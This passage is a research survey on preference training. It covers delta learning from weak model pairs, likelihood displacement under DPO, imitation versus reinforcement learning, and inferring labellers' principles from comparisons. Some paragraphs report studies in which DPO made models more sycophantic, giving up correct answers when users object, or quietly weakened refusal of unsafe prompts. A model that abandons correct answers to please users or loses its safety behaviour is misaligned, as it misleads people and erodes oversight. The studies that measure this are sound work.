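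In a second experiment, the responses in each pair differed in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 50,000 pairs, with its own answer as the chosen response and a smaller Llama model's answer as the rejected one. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but no chosen response was better than what the model could already write.

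The largest experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. The researchers replaced the strong models and the GPT-4o judge with two small models and always treated the larger model's answer as better.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's average | Rejected model's average | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
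| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | — | — | 63.0 |

The best weak pair performed as well as the original data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 and those in the original data at 4.44. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger quality gap led to better results up to about 0.55 points on the same scale, after which the gains levelled off.

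### Why the difference can be right when both answers are wrong

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that here sorts inputs into two classes. A vector θ\* represents the perfect classifier, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its own vector and θ\*. Two teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the labels of the better teacher, θ<sub>c</sub>, to those of the worse one, θ<sub>r</sub>. The average update points in the direction

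$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Each teacher's vector is part truth, along θ\*, and part error, at right angles to it. The better teacher has more of the truth, so the difference leans towards θ\* even if both teachers are poor. The errors stay in the update too, and they do harm if they reinforce the student's own. The student can improve if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_c-e_r\rangle>0$$

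Here α is the cosine of the angle between a model's vector and θ\*, *e* is the error part of that vector after scaling to length one, and the subscript 0 stands for the student. The first term is the useful signal, and the second is the overlap between the teachers' errors and the student's. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. At least 90% of teacher pairs would help a student that is 80% accurate if the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

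The proof guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the teachers' errors in this example are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the student can reach only about 80.2%, even with perfectly measured updates. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction, most of the error cancels and the student can reach about 87%. Teachers from the same model family would therefore make better pairs, because they probably make similar mistakes.

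### What must the model already know?

The student in the proof receives the same inputs as its teachers and only has to weigh them differently. The equivalent for a language model would be making better use of knowledge it already has. The benchmark scores for the best pair, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, partly fit this.

| Benchmark | Tülu before | Chosen model | Tülu after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
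| School-level word problems (GSM8K) | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| Recall of little-known facts (PopQA) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |

Tülu overtook the chosen model by a wide margin at following instructions, and copying can't explain that. The chosen model was twice as good as Tülu at harder mathematics, so its text may have worked partly as demonstrations there. Tülu's recall of facts improved by only 2.1 points.

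Suppose the training pairs concern medicines other than paracetamol, and the winner always states a dose while the loser refers the user to the label. The model could learn to state doses in general. It would then answer the paracetamol question more often with whatever limit it picked up in pretraining, whether that was the correct 4 g or an incorrect 6 g.

Later work extended delta learning to models that write out long reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, says that further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but pairing the same reasoning with worse responses gave a useful signal. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Lee, Zhou and colleagues found that pairs from two weak reasoning models helped an 8-billion-parameter model about as much as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with checked answers.

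Lee and colleagues also varied whether the chosen and rejected solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems were correct. The starting model scored about 71.1%. Training it to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones raised this to 73.0%, but training it to prefer one wrong solution to another still gave 71.9%, and even training it to prefer wrong solutions to correct ones brought a gain. They conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may instead come from DPO on this kind of text, regardless of the labels. Reversing the labels did cause harm in Geng and colleagues' work, but their candidates came from two models of different ability, while Lee and colleagues sampled both from the same model.

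### Learning the wrong difference

Two models differ in more than quality, and the label can't tell the learner which differences matter. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single irrelevant feature predicts the label when one model writes all the winners and another writes all the losers. If the feature appears in a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of winners and *p*<sub>r</sub> of losers, the best guess from that feature alone is right with probability

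$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of answers and the smaller one in 30%, a learner that relies only on bold text gets 80% of the labels right, and more data from the same two models doesn't help.

Their experiments were much less favourable to delta learning. DPO on a dataset with many source models and an LLM judge raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.8 points. With the same prompts but responses from a single pair of models, the score fell by an average of 0.14 points across several such pairs. In one pair, a classifier given only formatting could separate the winners from the losers perfectly on school-level mathematics. Using nine source models without a judge improved the results for three of four trained models, but not to the level of the original dataset. The original also had a judge and different responses, so formatting may explain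 only part of the gap.

The contrast with Geng and colleagues, who matched judged data with a single pair, remains unexplained. Both groups trained models of up to 8 billion parameters but used different prompts, source models and starting models. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered a stronger model's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points.

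A learner can pick up behaviour that none of the candidates shows. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 showed the model giving in wrongly.

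In half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote the winning responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the losing ones. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on this half alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and reversing the labels lowered that rate to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen responses from the full dataset caused less than half of DPO's increase. The trained model therefore learned to give in mainly from the contrast between the two source models, even though this behaviour was not visible in any single pair.

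Selecting pairs can have a similar effect. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduces a method that takes a system prompt describing some trait and keeps the ordinary preference pairs whose winners that prompt would most favour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that, without the prompt, DPO on the selected pairs strengthens the trait more than DPO on random pairs. According to lecture notes from MIT, such training is best understood as amplifying tendencies the model already had. This fits the paracetamol example, in which a contrast can bring out a habit of stating doses but can't supply a dose the model never learned.

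### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Even when a candidate contains the right content, DPO may not make it more likely. The loss depends on how likely the preferred candidate is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both lose probability. Suppose each starts at 0.40, and training takes the preferred one to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 0.69 of the probability has moved to answers outside the pair.

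In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. The fall is harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good. To see where it goes, they trained models to respond to a statement with one token of agreement or disagreement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

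| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed; variants of "yes" rose |

This happens because a model scores each token by comparing the token's vector with an internal state. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". In a simplified example, the tokens lie on one scale of negativity, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.3. The difference is −0.3, and adding it to the state changes the score of "Yes" by +0.3, "No" by −0.3 and "Never" by −0.39. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

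For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of the candidates with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

*H*<sup>+</sup> and *H*<sup>−</sup> are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. In tests, pairs with higher scores caused larger falls, while the number of edits separating the two texts predicted the size of the fall poorly.

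The effect can undo safety training. The researchers took models that already refused most of a set of unsafe prompts, sampled two responses to each prompt, and labelled refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the label only ranked one refusal above another. DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

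Strong candidates can also cause displacement. When Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 72B Qwen model with responses from the 14B or 32B one, training on the pairs made Tülu worse and lowered the probability of both responses. They suspect that the training made good answers less likely along with the slightly worse ones. A model can therefore fail to learn from excellent answers even when they are the preferred responses in its training data.

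Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer a complementary explanation in *Differential Information*. They describe what training adds by dividing each response's new probability by its probability in the starting model, then rescaling the ratios to sum to one. Suppose training changes a model's probabilities for three answers from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rescaled ratios are about 0.17, 0.36 and 0.47, which are more evenly spread than the original probabilities. Won and colleagues argue that such an update flattens the model's distribution. Preferred responses are often among those the model already favours, so flattening lowers their probability.

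They expect this when preferences reward many qualities at once, such as style, safety and helpfulness. On two general instruction datasets, their estimates of the spread were higher than for the starting model, and the preferred responses became less likely during DPO. The argument linking spread to flattening is qualitative, and the estimates are unstable. The argument also fits less well with the "No" and "Never" experiment, where the similarity of the tokens seems a simpler explanation.

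Won and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that raises the probability of preferred responses while keeping the probability of rejected ones from rising. It did worse than most ordinary DPO runs on open-ended requests but better across eight question-answering benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge or reasoning. Spreading probability over many answers may help with a request for a poem, but it may help less with a question that has few acceptable answers, such as one about a maximum dose.

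## What do experiments comparing imitation with reinforcement learning show?

Many papers train one copy of a model on demonstrations and another with reinforcement learning, then compare the results. Most of these experiments change several things at once, so they don't isolate what a learner loses when pairwise preferences replace reference answers.

A controlled test would keep the prompts and responses fixed and change only the labels. In most of these experiments, though, the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer against the correct one, not from pairwise preferences, so part of the reference answer is still used. The training text also differs, because SFT usually imitates a person or a stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning is on-policy (it uses responses sampled from the model being trained). Reinforcement learning also tends to use several responses per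 prompt, where SFT uses one. The experiment with 13 trained parameters had all of these problems.

### Summaries that people preferred to the references

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models on people's comparisons of summaries. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated the posters' summaries. Longer summaries explain some of this success, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons about 65% of the time.

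A perfect imitator would write summaries exactly as good as the references, so it would win half of its comparisons with them. The Llama 2 paper argues that training on comparisons has no such limit. An imitator can also exceed the limit if it always picks a likely next word, because it then avoids some of the mistakes that individual writers make. On a dataset of news articles, an SFT model sampled this way already beat the references.

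The Reddit references also set a low limit on what imitation could achieve. The posters had written them for their own purposes, while the labellers judged how well a summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post. One poster asked for advice about a first date that involved cycling to the beach. The reference left out the cycling, but the summary from the model trained on comparisons included it. Such models improved most in covering important information, so the comparisons added a requirement that many references didn't meet.

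Stiennon and colleagues did not train a baseline on an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, because the comparisons alone took thousands of hours of labelling. Their result therefore doesn't show whether carefully written references would have worked as well. As the researchers optimised harder against an early reward model trained on comparisons, the summaries improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

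### Why does a reward model help if it adds no information?

A reward model can't contain more information about the labellers than their comparisons supplied, however many new responses it scores. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward model produces the same model as fitting the language model directly to the comparisons. The conditions are that the reward model and the language model can represent the same scoring functions, and that training finds the exact optimum.

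In practice, training a reward model first often works better than training directly on the human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO throughout so that any difference couldn't come from the optimiser. The offline version trained on human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the language model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the number of human comparisons.

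The experiments tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that the extra samples didn't simply make optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when all the training summaries came from one model, which suggests that reward models didn't benefit only from varied data.

The remaining explanation is that judging is easier to learn than generating. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to train a good judge but not to train a good generator directly. Reinforcement learning then finds responses that the judge scores highly, which takes computation but no further labels.

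This explanation predicts that the advantage should shrink when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases:

| Task | Why the gap should close | Gain from online training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | It shouldn't | 10–12 points |
| Two-word summaries | Writing becomes about as simple as judging | About 1 point at most |
| Summaries ranked by word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | A judge has to know each reference | None |

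A reward model much smaller than the language model also selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. But the two-word test has another possible explanation. Far fewer two-word summaries are plausible, so the original pairs may already have included most of the good ones, leaving little for new samples to add.

The word-overlap test resembles the paracetamol question, where judging an answer requires knowing the same fact as writing one. If Swamy and colleagues are right, training through a reward model should improve the clarity of an answer more than the accuracy of the dose it gives.

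These experiments compare two ways of using the same preferences, and neither way uses demonstrations in place of comparisons. One of the paper's theorems does concern demonstrations. It covers a method that treats each demonstration as better than a response the model has just written, much as DITTO does. With a linear loss, the model's own responses contribute nothing on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

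The average update is then the same as SFT's. Nobody has judged the model's responses, so pairing them with demonstrations adds no information. DITTO outperformed SFT alone, using DPO's logistic loss, which the theorem doesn't cover. Its advantage must therefore come from how it uses the demonstrations.

### When do demonstrations need fewer examples?

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with rewards in a setting simple enough for proofs. A model receives a prompt and writes a string of *T* bits. SFT trains the model on *n* demonstrations. Best-of-*N* leaves the starting model unchanged and trains a separate reward model to predict whether a string is right, using *n* labelled strings sampled from the starting model. To answer a new prompt, the starting model writes *N* strings and the reward model picks one. In the main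 case, a string is right if its last bit is right, as when a teacher marks only the final answer to a mathematics problem.

Suppose some model in the class being trained can produce every correct bit, and the demonstrations contain no errors or variation. Leaving out constants, the errors are then at most

$$\text{SFT: }\frac{d\,\log T}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{best-of-}N\text{: }\frac{d\,T\log n}{n\,[-\log(1-\alpha)]}$$

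where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is, and α is the lowest coverage for any prompt. For SFT, going from 30 bits to 300 multiplies the bound by less than 1.7. For best-of-*N*, it multiplies the bound by 10. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this linear growth is unavoidable in some cases, although the error they guarantee there is small, at 1/256.

A demonstration shows the correct bit at every position, but a label for the last bit gives only the result of a chain of *T* steps, so the learner has to infer the steps from the outcomes. If the label covers the whole string, best-of-*N* also depends on log *T*, because a string marked correct is then as informative as a demonstration.

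### Two ways for imitation to fail

The result can reverse if no model in the class predicts every bit correctly. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which SFT earns zero reward no matter how many demonstrations it receives, even though another model in the class would earn full reward.

One cause is that SFT weights every token equally. Suppose model A gets only the first nine of ten bits right, and model B gets only the last one right. A scores better under SFT because it makes one error instead of nine, but B earns the reward, which depends only on the last bit.

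The other cause is that SFT trains the model to continue correct text, a practice called teacher forcing. When the model answers a real prompt, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. In this made-up example, the correct string is 111 and only the last bit counts:

| Text so far | Correct next bit | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
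| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | not in the demonstrations | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | not in the demonstrations | 0 | 1 |

C makes one error on the demonstration and D makes two, so SFT selects C. But both start with a 0 when they generate their own output. C then generates 000 and fails, while D generates 001 and succeeds. Giving the last bit more weight wouldn't help, because C already predicts it correctly during training.

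Best-of-*N* avoids both problems because its labels concern complete strings that the starting model wrote. It can fail if none of the *N* samples is right or if the reward model misjudges one of them. If the reward model is wrong about a share κ of samples, the chance of failure is at most

$$(1-\alpha)^N+N\kappa$$

With κ = 1% and coverage of 50%, six samples keep this bound below 8%. With coverage of 2%, the lowest possible bound is 84%, reached at about 35 samples. Selection is therefore a reliable alternative only if the starting model gives right answers fairly often.

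Varied demonstrations can also slow SFT down. Somerstep and colleagues describe a case in which the right model is available but the demonstrations differ from its output, and the number of demonstrations SFT needs grows in proportion to *T*. People who write reference answers also vary in their wording, so this case may be closer to ordinary practice than one with exact demonstrations.

These proofs use binary rewards, not preferences, as labels. Best-of-*N* needs only the order of the scores, so a reward model trained on comparisons could in principle replace the binary rewards, though the method would still need coverage. The growth rates don't carry over directly, because comparing two wrong strings doesn't show that either is wrong, as a binary reward would.

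### Does imitation memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

The best-known experiment on this question comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In one task, a card game, the model has to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model navigates city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and is tested with relative ones such as "left". The prompt always states the current rule.

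Both methods started from the same Llama-3.2-Vision-11B model, which had already received some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates in the card game and per-step accuracy in navigation, all under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
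| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

SFT clearly did harm here, but the experiment gave reinforcement learning detailed feedback and repeated attempts as well as a different type of label. In the card game, the program awarded 5 points for a correct equation and deducted 1 to 3 points for an error, depending on its type. The model also received a written message when an attempt failed, and it could try again. Each SFT demonstration was a single correct answer. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the text version of the card game by 0.48 percentage points when the model had one attempt, and by 5.99 when it had ten.

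Chu and colleagues tried SFT on sequences that included errors and feedback, and performance under the new rule still fell. They concluded that memorization comes from SFT itself. But a model could not learn from either method's training data that the rule in the prompt matters. If face cards always count as 10 in training, a model that uses the rule and a model that ignores it produce the same equations, so they match the same demonstrations and earn the same rewards. The difference in the test must come from how far each method moved the model away from its earlier tendency to follow instructions.

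*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) offers a reason why SFT might move it further. Written as reinforcement learning, the SFT update for a demonstration *y*\* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The numerator is the exact-match reward, and the denominator makes the weight larger when the demonstration is less likely. If the model writes the demonstration once in 1,000 attempts, its weight is 1,000. An ordinary reward of 1 lacks this factor, so the average update towards that text is a thousand times smaller. According to Jiang and colleagues, one proposed remedy scales each token's loss by its predicted probability. This scaling would also weaken SFT's ability to teach content the model almost never produces.

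### Changing the demonstrations

Later studies have mostly tried to close the gap by improving the SFT data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It gave SFT-trained models a new rule in the prompt but scored their answers by the old one. In Sokoban, the models scored about as well as in training, so they had learned the puzzle but were ignoring the new instruction.

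The researchers then varied the rules in the training prompts. In Sokoban, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with random words in each example and explained the words in the prompt. SFT models trained on these examples followed new rules much better. The demonstrations now contained the missing information, because a model that ignored the prompt could no longer predict the answer.

Varied prompts didn't prepare the models for harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes. For those, Lin and colleagues added demonstrations with written-out reasoning, and the combination matched or surpassed reinforcement learning. However, rewards had helped to produce the demonstrations, because the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, and the researchers kept only its correct answers.

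Stopping SFT earlier may also be enough. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, tracked performance on the card game's new rule throughout training:

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Reinforcement learning recovered three-quarters of the performance Llama had lost and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but neither model exceeded its best result during SFT. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities that too much SFT has damaged. The evidence is stronger for Llama, because Qwen's entire drop was roughly the size of the standard error, which is about 2.5 percentage points if the test used 234 hands, as the percentages suggest.

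### Matching the amount of text

The number of training responses also matters. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem scored lower, though it did better when the solutions came from the copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning than when they came from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

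Reinforcement learning had used eight solutions per problem, so the researchers enlarged the SFT datasets to match. SFT on about 39,000 correct solutions, the number found during reinforcement learning, came close to reinforcement learning on general reasoning. When the researchers added about 98,000 incorrect solutions, the two performed equally well. SFT on a mixture of the same total size, with 90% of the text from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, performed even better.

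Imitating wrong solutions helps because they can contain many correct steps. The larger datasets also included more of the rare solution methods, which Hou and colleagues think is why models trained on them generalize better. Most of the text in the best mixture came from a model already improved by reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations can pass on what a model learned that way, but human reference answers wouldn't contain those lessons.

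Some of the original gap may have been due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7% and the one that imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in many of the responses. On ACPBench, a test of planning, SFT on the reinforcement learning model's solutions scored 58.0, compared with 50.1 for reinforcement learning itself.

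*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise concludes that generalization depends on the optimisation, the data and the model's ability, rather than being fixed by the SFT loss. For models that process images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT data.

### What demonstrations add to rewards

A model can learn different things from imitation and reinforcement learning, even with the same problems and the same starting model. In *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems, each with a demonstration from DeepSeek-R1.

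| Training | AIME 2025 | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT | 22.3 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.3 | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 23.1 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Prefix method | 26.4 | 51.8 | 58.4 |

The mathematics averages for SFT and reinforcement learning are close, but SFT did better on the AIME 2025 competition, where the starting model rarely succeeded. This would be expected if low coverage limits reinforcement learning. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to about two of them.

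In the prefix method, which the researchers developed, one of the model's attempts at each problem begins with part of the demonstration, and the model writes the rest. If that attempt earns a higher reward than the others, training makes both the demonstration part and the model's continuation more likely. The demonstration provides a start that the model might not have found, and the reward depends on whether that start leads to a correct answer.

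According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, some of the gains reported for such combined methods over SFT followed by reinforcement learning came from bugs in the training software. Once researchers fixed the bugs, that sequence performed best. The survey also cites evidence that SFT helps later reinforcement learning mainly when the starting model is weak, and can harm a strong one. Without SFT, the base model in Chu and colleagues' card game wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer, and every attempt at reinforcement learning failed.

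## Can the specification be read back out of a set of comparisons?

Labellers usually have reasons for their choices, and those reasons reflect the specification. If developers could infer the reasons from the labels, they could write down what a model would learn from the comparisons and correct it before training. But different reasons can produce the same label, as the first paracetamol comparison showed.

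### One label, three explanations

Suppose candidate A states the 4 g paracetamol limit in three friendly sentences, while candidate B tells the user in one curt sentence to read the packet. A labeller prefers A. The reason could be the dose, the length, the tone or some combination. If each feature adds a fixed weight to a Bradley–Terry score, the log odds that A wins are

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)} = w_{\text{dose}}+w_{\text{length}}+w_{\text{tone}}$$

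Repeating the comparison improves the estimate of the sum but never of the separate weights. The two labellers in the table have the same sum. In the second pair, C states the limit in one curt sentence, while D has three friendly sentences that omit it.

| | Dose | Length | Tone | A beats B | C beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 92% | 82% |
| Labeller 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 92% | 8% |

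Labels comparing A and B cannot distinguish the two labellers, no matter how many are collected, even though the two usually make opposite choices between C and D.

Three pairs, each differing in only one of the three features, would separate the explanations. For the dose, both candidates would have the same length and tone, but one would state the limit where the other has a neutral sentence. Each pair's win rate then depends on a single weight, provided the weights add up. If a friendly tone helps only when the dose is missing, labellers have to judge tone both with and without the dose. Covering every combination of the three features takes twelve such pairs.

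Ordinary preference data rarely has this form. In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, two different models wrote the candidates for each prompt, so the candidates can differ in many ways at once. The researchers used RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies correctness and style separately, to test reward models trained on this data. For RM-Bench's chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a good answer and then a copy with an inserted error, sometimes only one word long. The benchmark also includes longer and more heavily formatted versions of the answers.

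A reward model trained on the English data ranked the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual data, the drop was much smaller, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both started from the same Llama model, so the training data probably explains the difference. A third model was trained only on coding comparisons, for which annotators had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. Its accuracy was 94.0% when the better answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but 52.2%, close to chance, when the worse answer was.

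### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a method in which a language model gives feedback by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process by starting with the labels and looking for principles that reproduce them. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the set of original labels and *p<sub>M</sub>*(*c*) the labels that model *M* gives when it follows constitution *c*, the aim is to find

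$$\arg\max_{c}\;\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match, and *n* is the largest number of principles allowed. The method, ICAI, has five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair and its label, then proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
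2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The method keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for one of the responses or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The method discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the best.

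An LLM judge tests the constitution by using it to relabel the pairs. On small artificial datasets with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream, the recovered principles often closely matched those rules.

Human labels are a harder test, because a modern language model's choices already match many human preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, GPT-4o's choices matched the labels about as often without a constitution as with one. The researchers therefore reversed every label, built constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed labels 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% with one. With 324 pairs for building and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%.

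The constitutions clearly changed GPT-4o's choices, but the simple rule of reversing every choice it made without a constitution would have matched the reversed labels more often, with about 73% agreement in the smaller test and 66% in the larger one. With the same constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels, so the principles helped only a model that could follow them.

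ICAI can also find preferences that nobody intended. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 comparisons. When one response in a pair had a numbered list, annotators preferred it about 73% of the time on AlpacaEval and 72% on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. The researchers warn that such a principle only correlates with the labels. Annotators may like lists, or the better answers may happen to contain them, the same ambiguity as in the paracetamol pair.

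### Finding the features that differ

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the main successor to ICAI, starts from the candidate responses instead of the labels. It distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair state a dose, the labels can't show whether annotators want one.

Their method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model names each feature by reading pairs in which it is strong. Finally, a regression estimates how feature *z<sub>j</sub>* affects the label while holding the difference in length, ℓ<sub>Δ</sub>, constant:

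$$P(y_A\succ y_B)=\sigma\big(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big)$$

Predictions from these features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance, on average across seven datasets. The method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as ICAI did.

One of its findings shows how easily a reader could infer the wrong principle from such a list. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators identified as politically centrist or left-wing. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The annotators probably wanted relevant answers, but a reward model could learn to avoid sustainability even when it is relevant.

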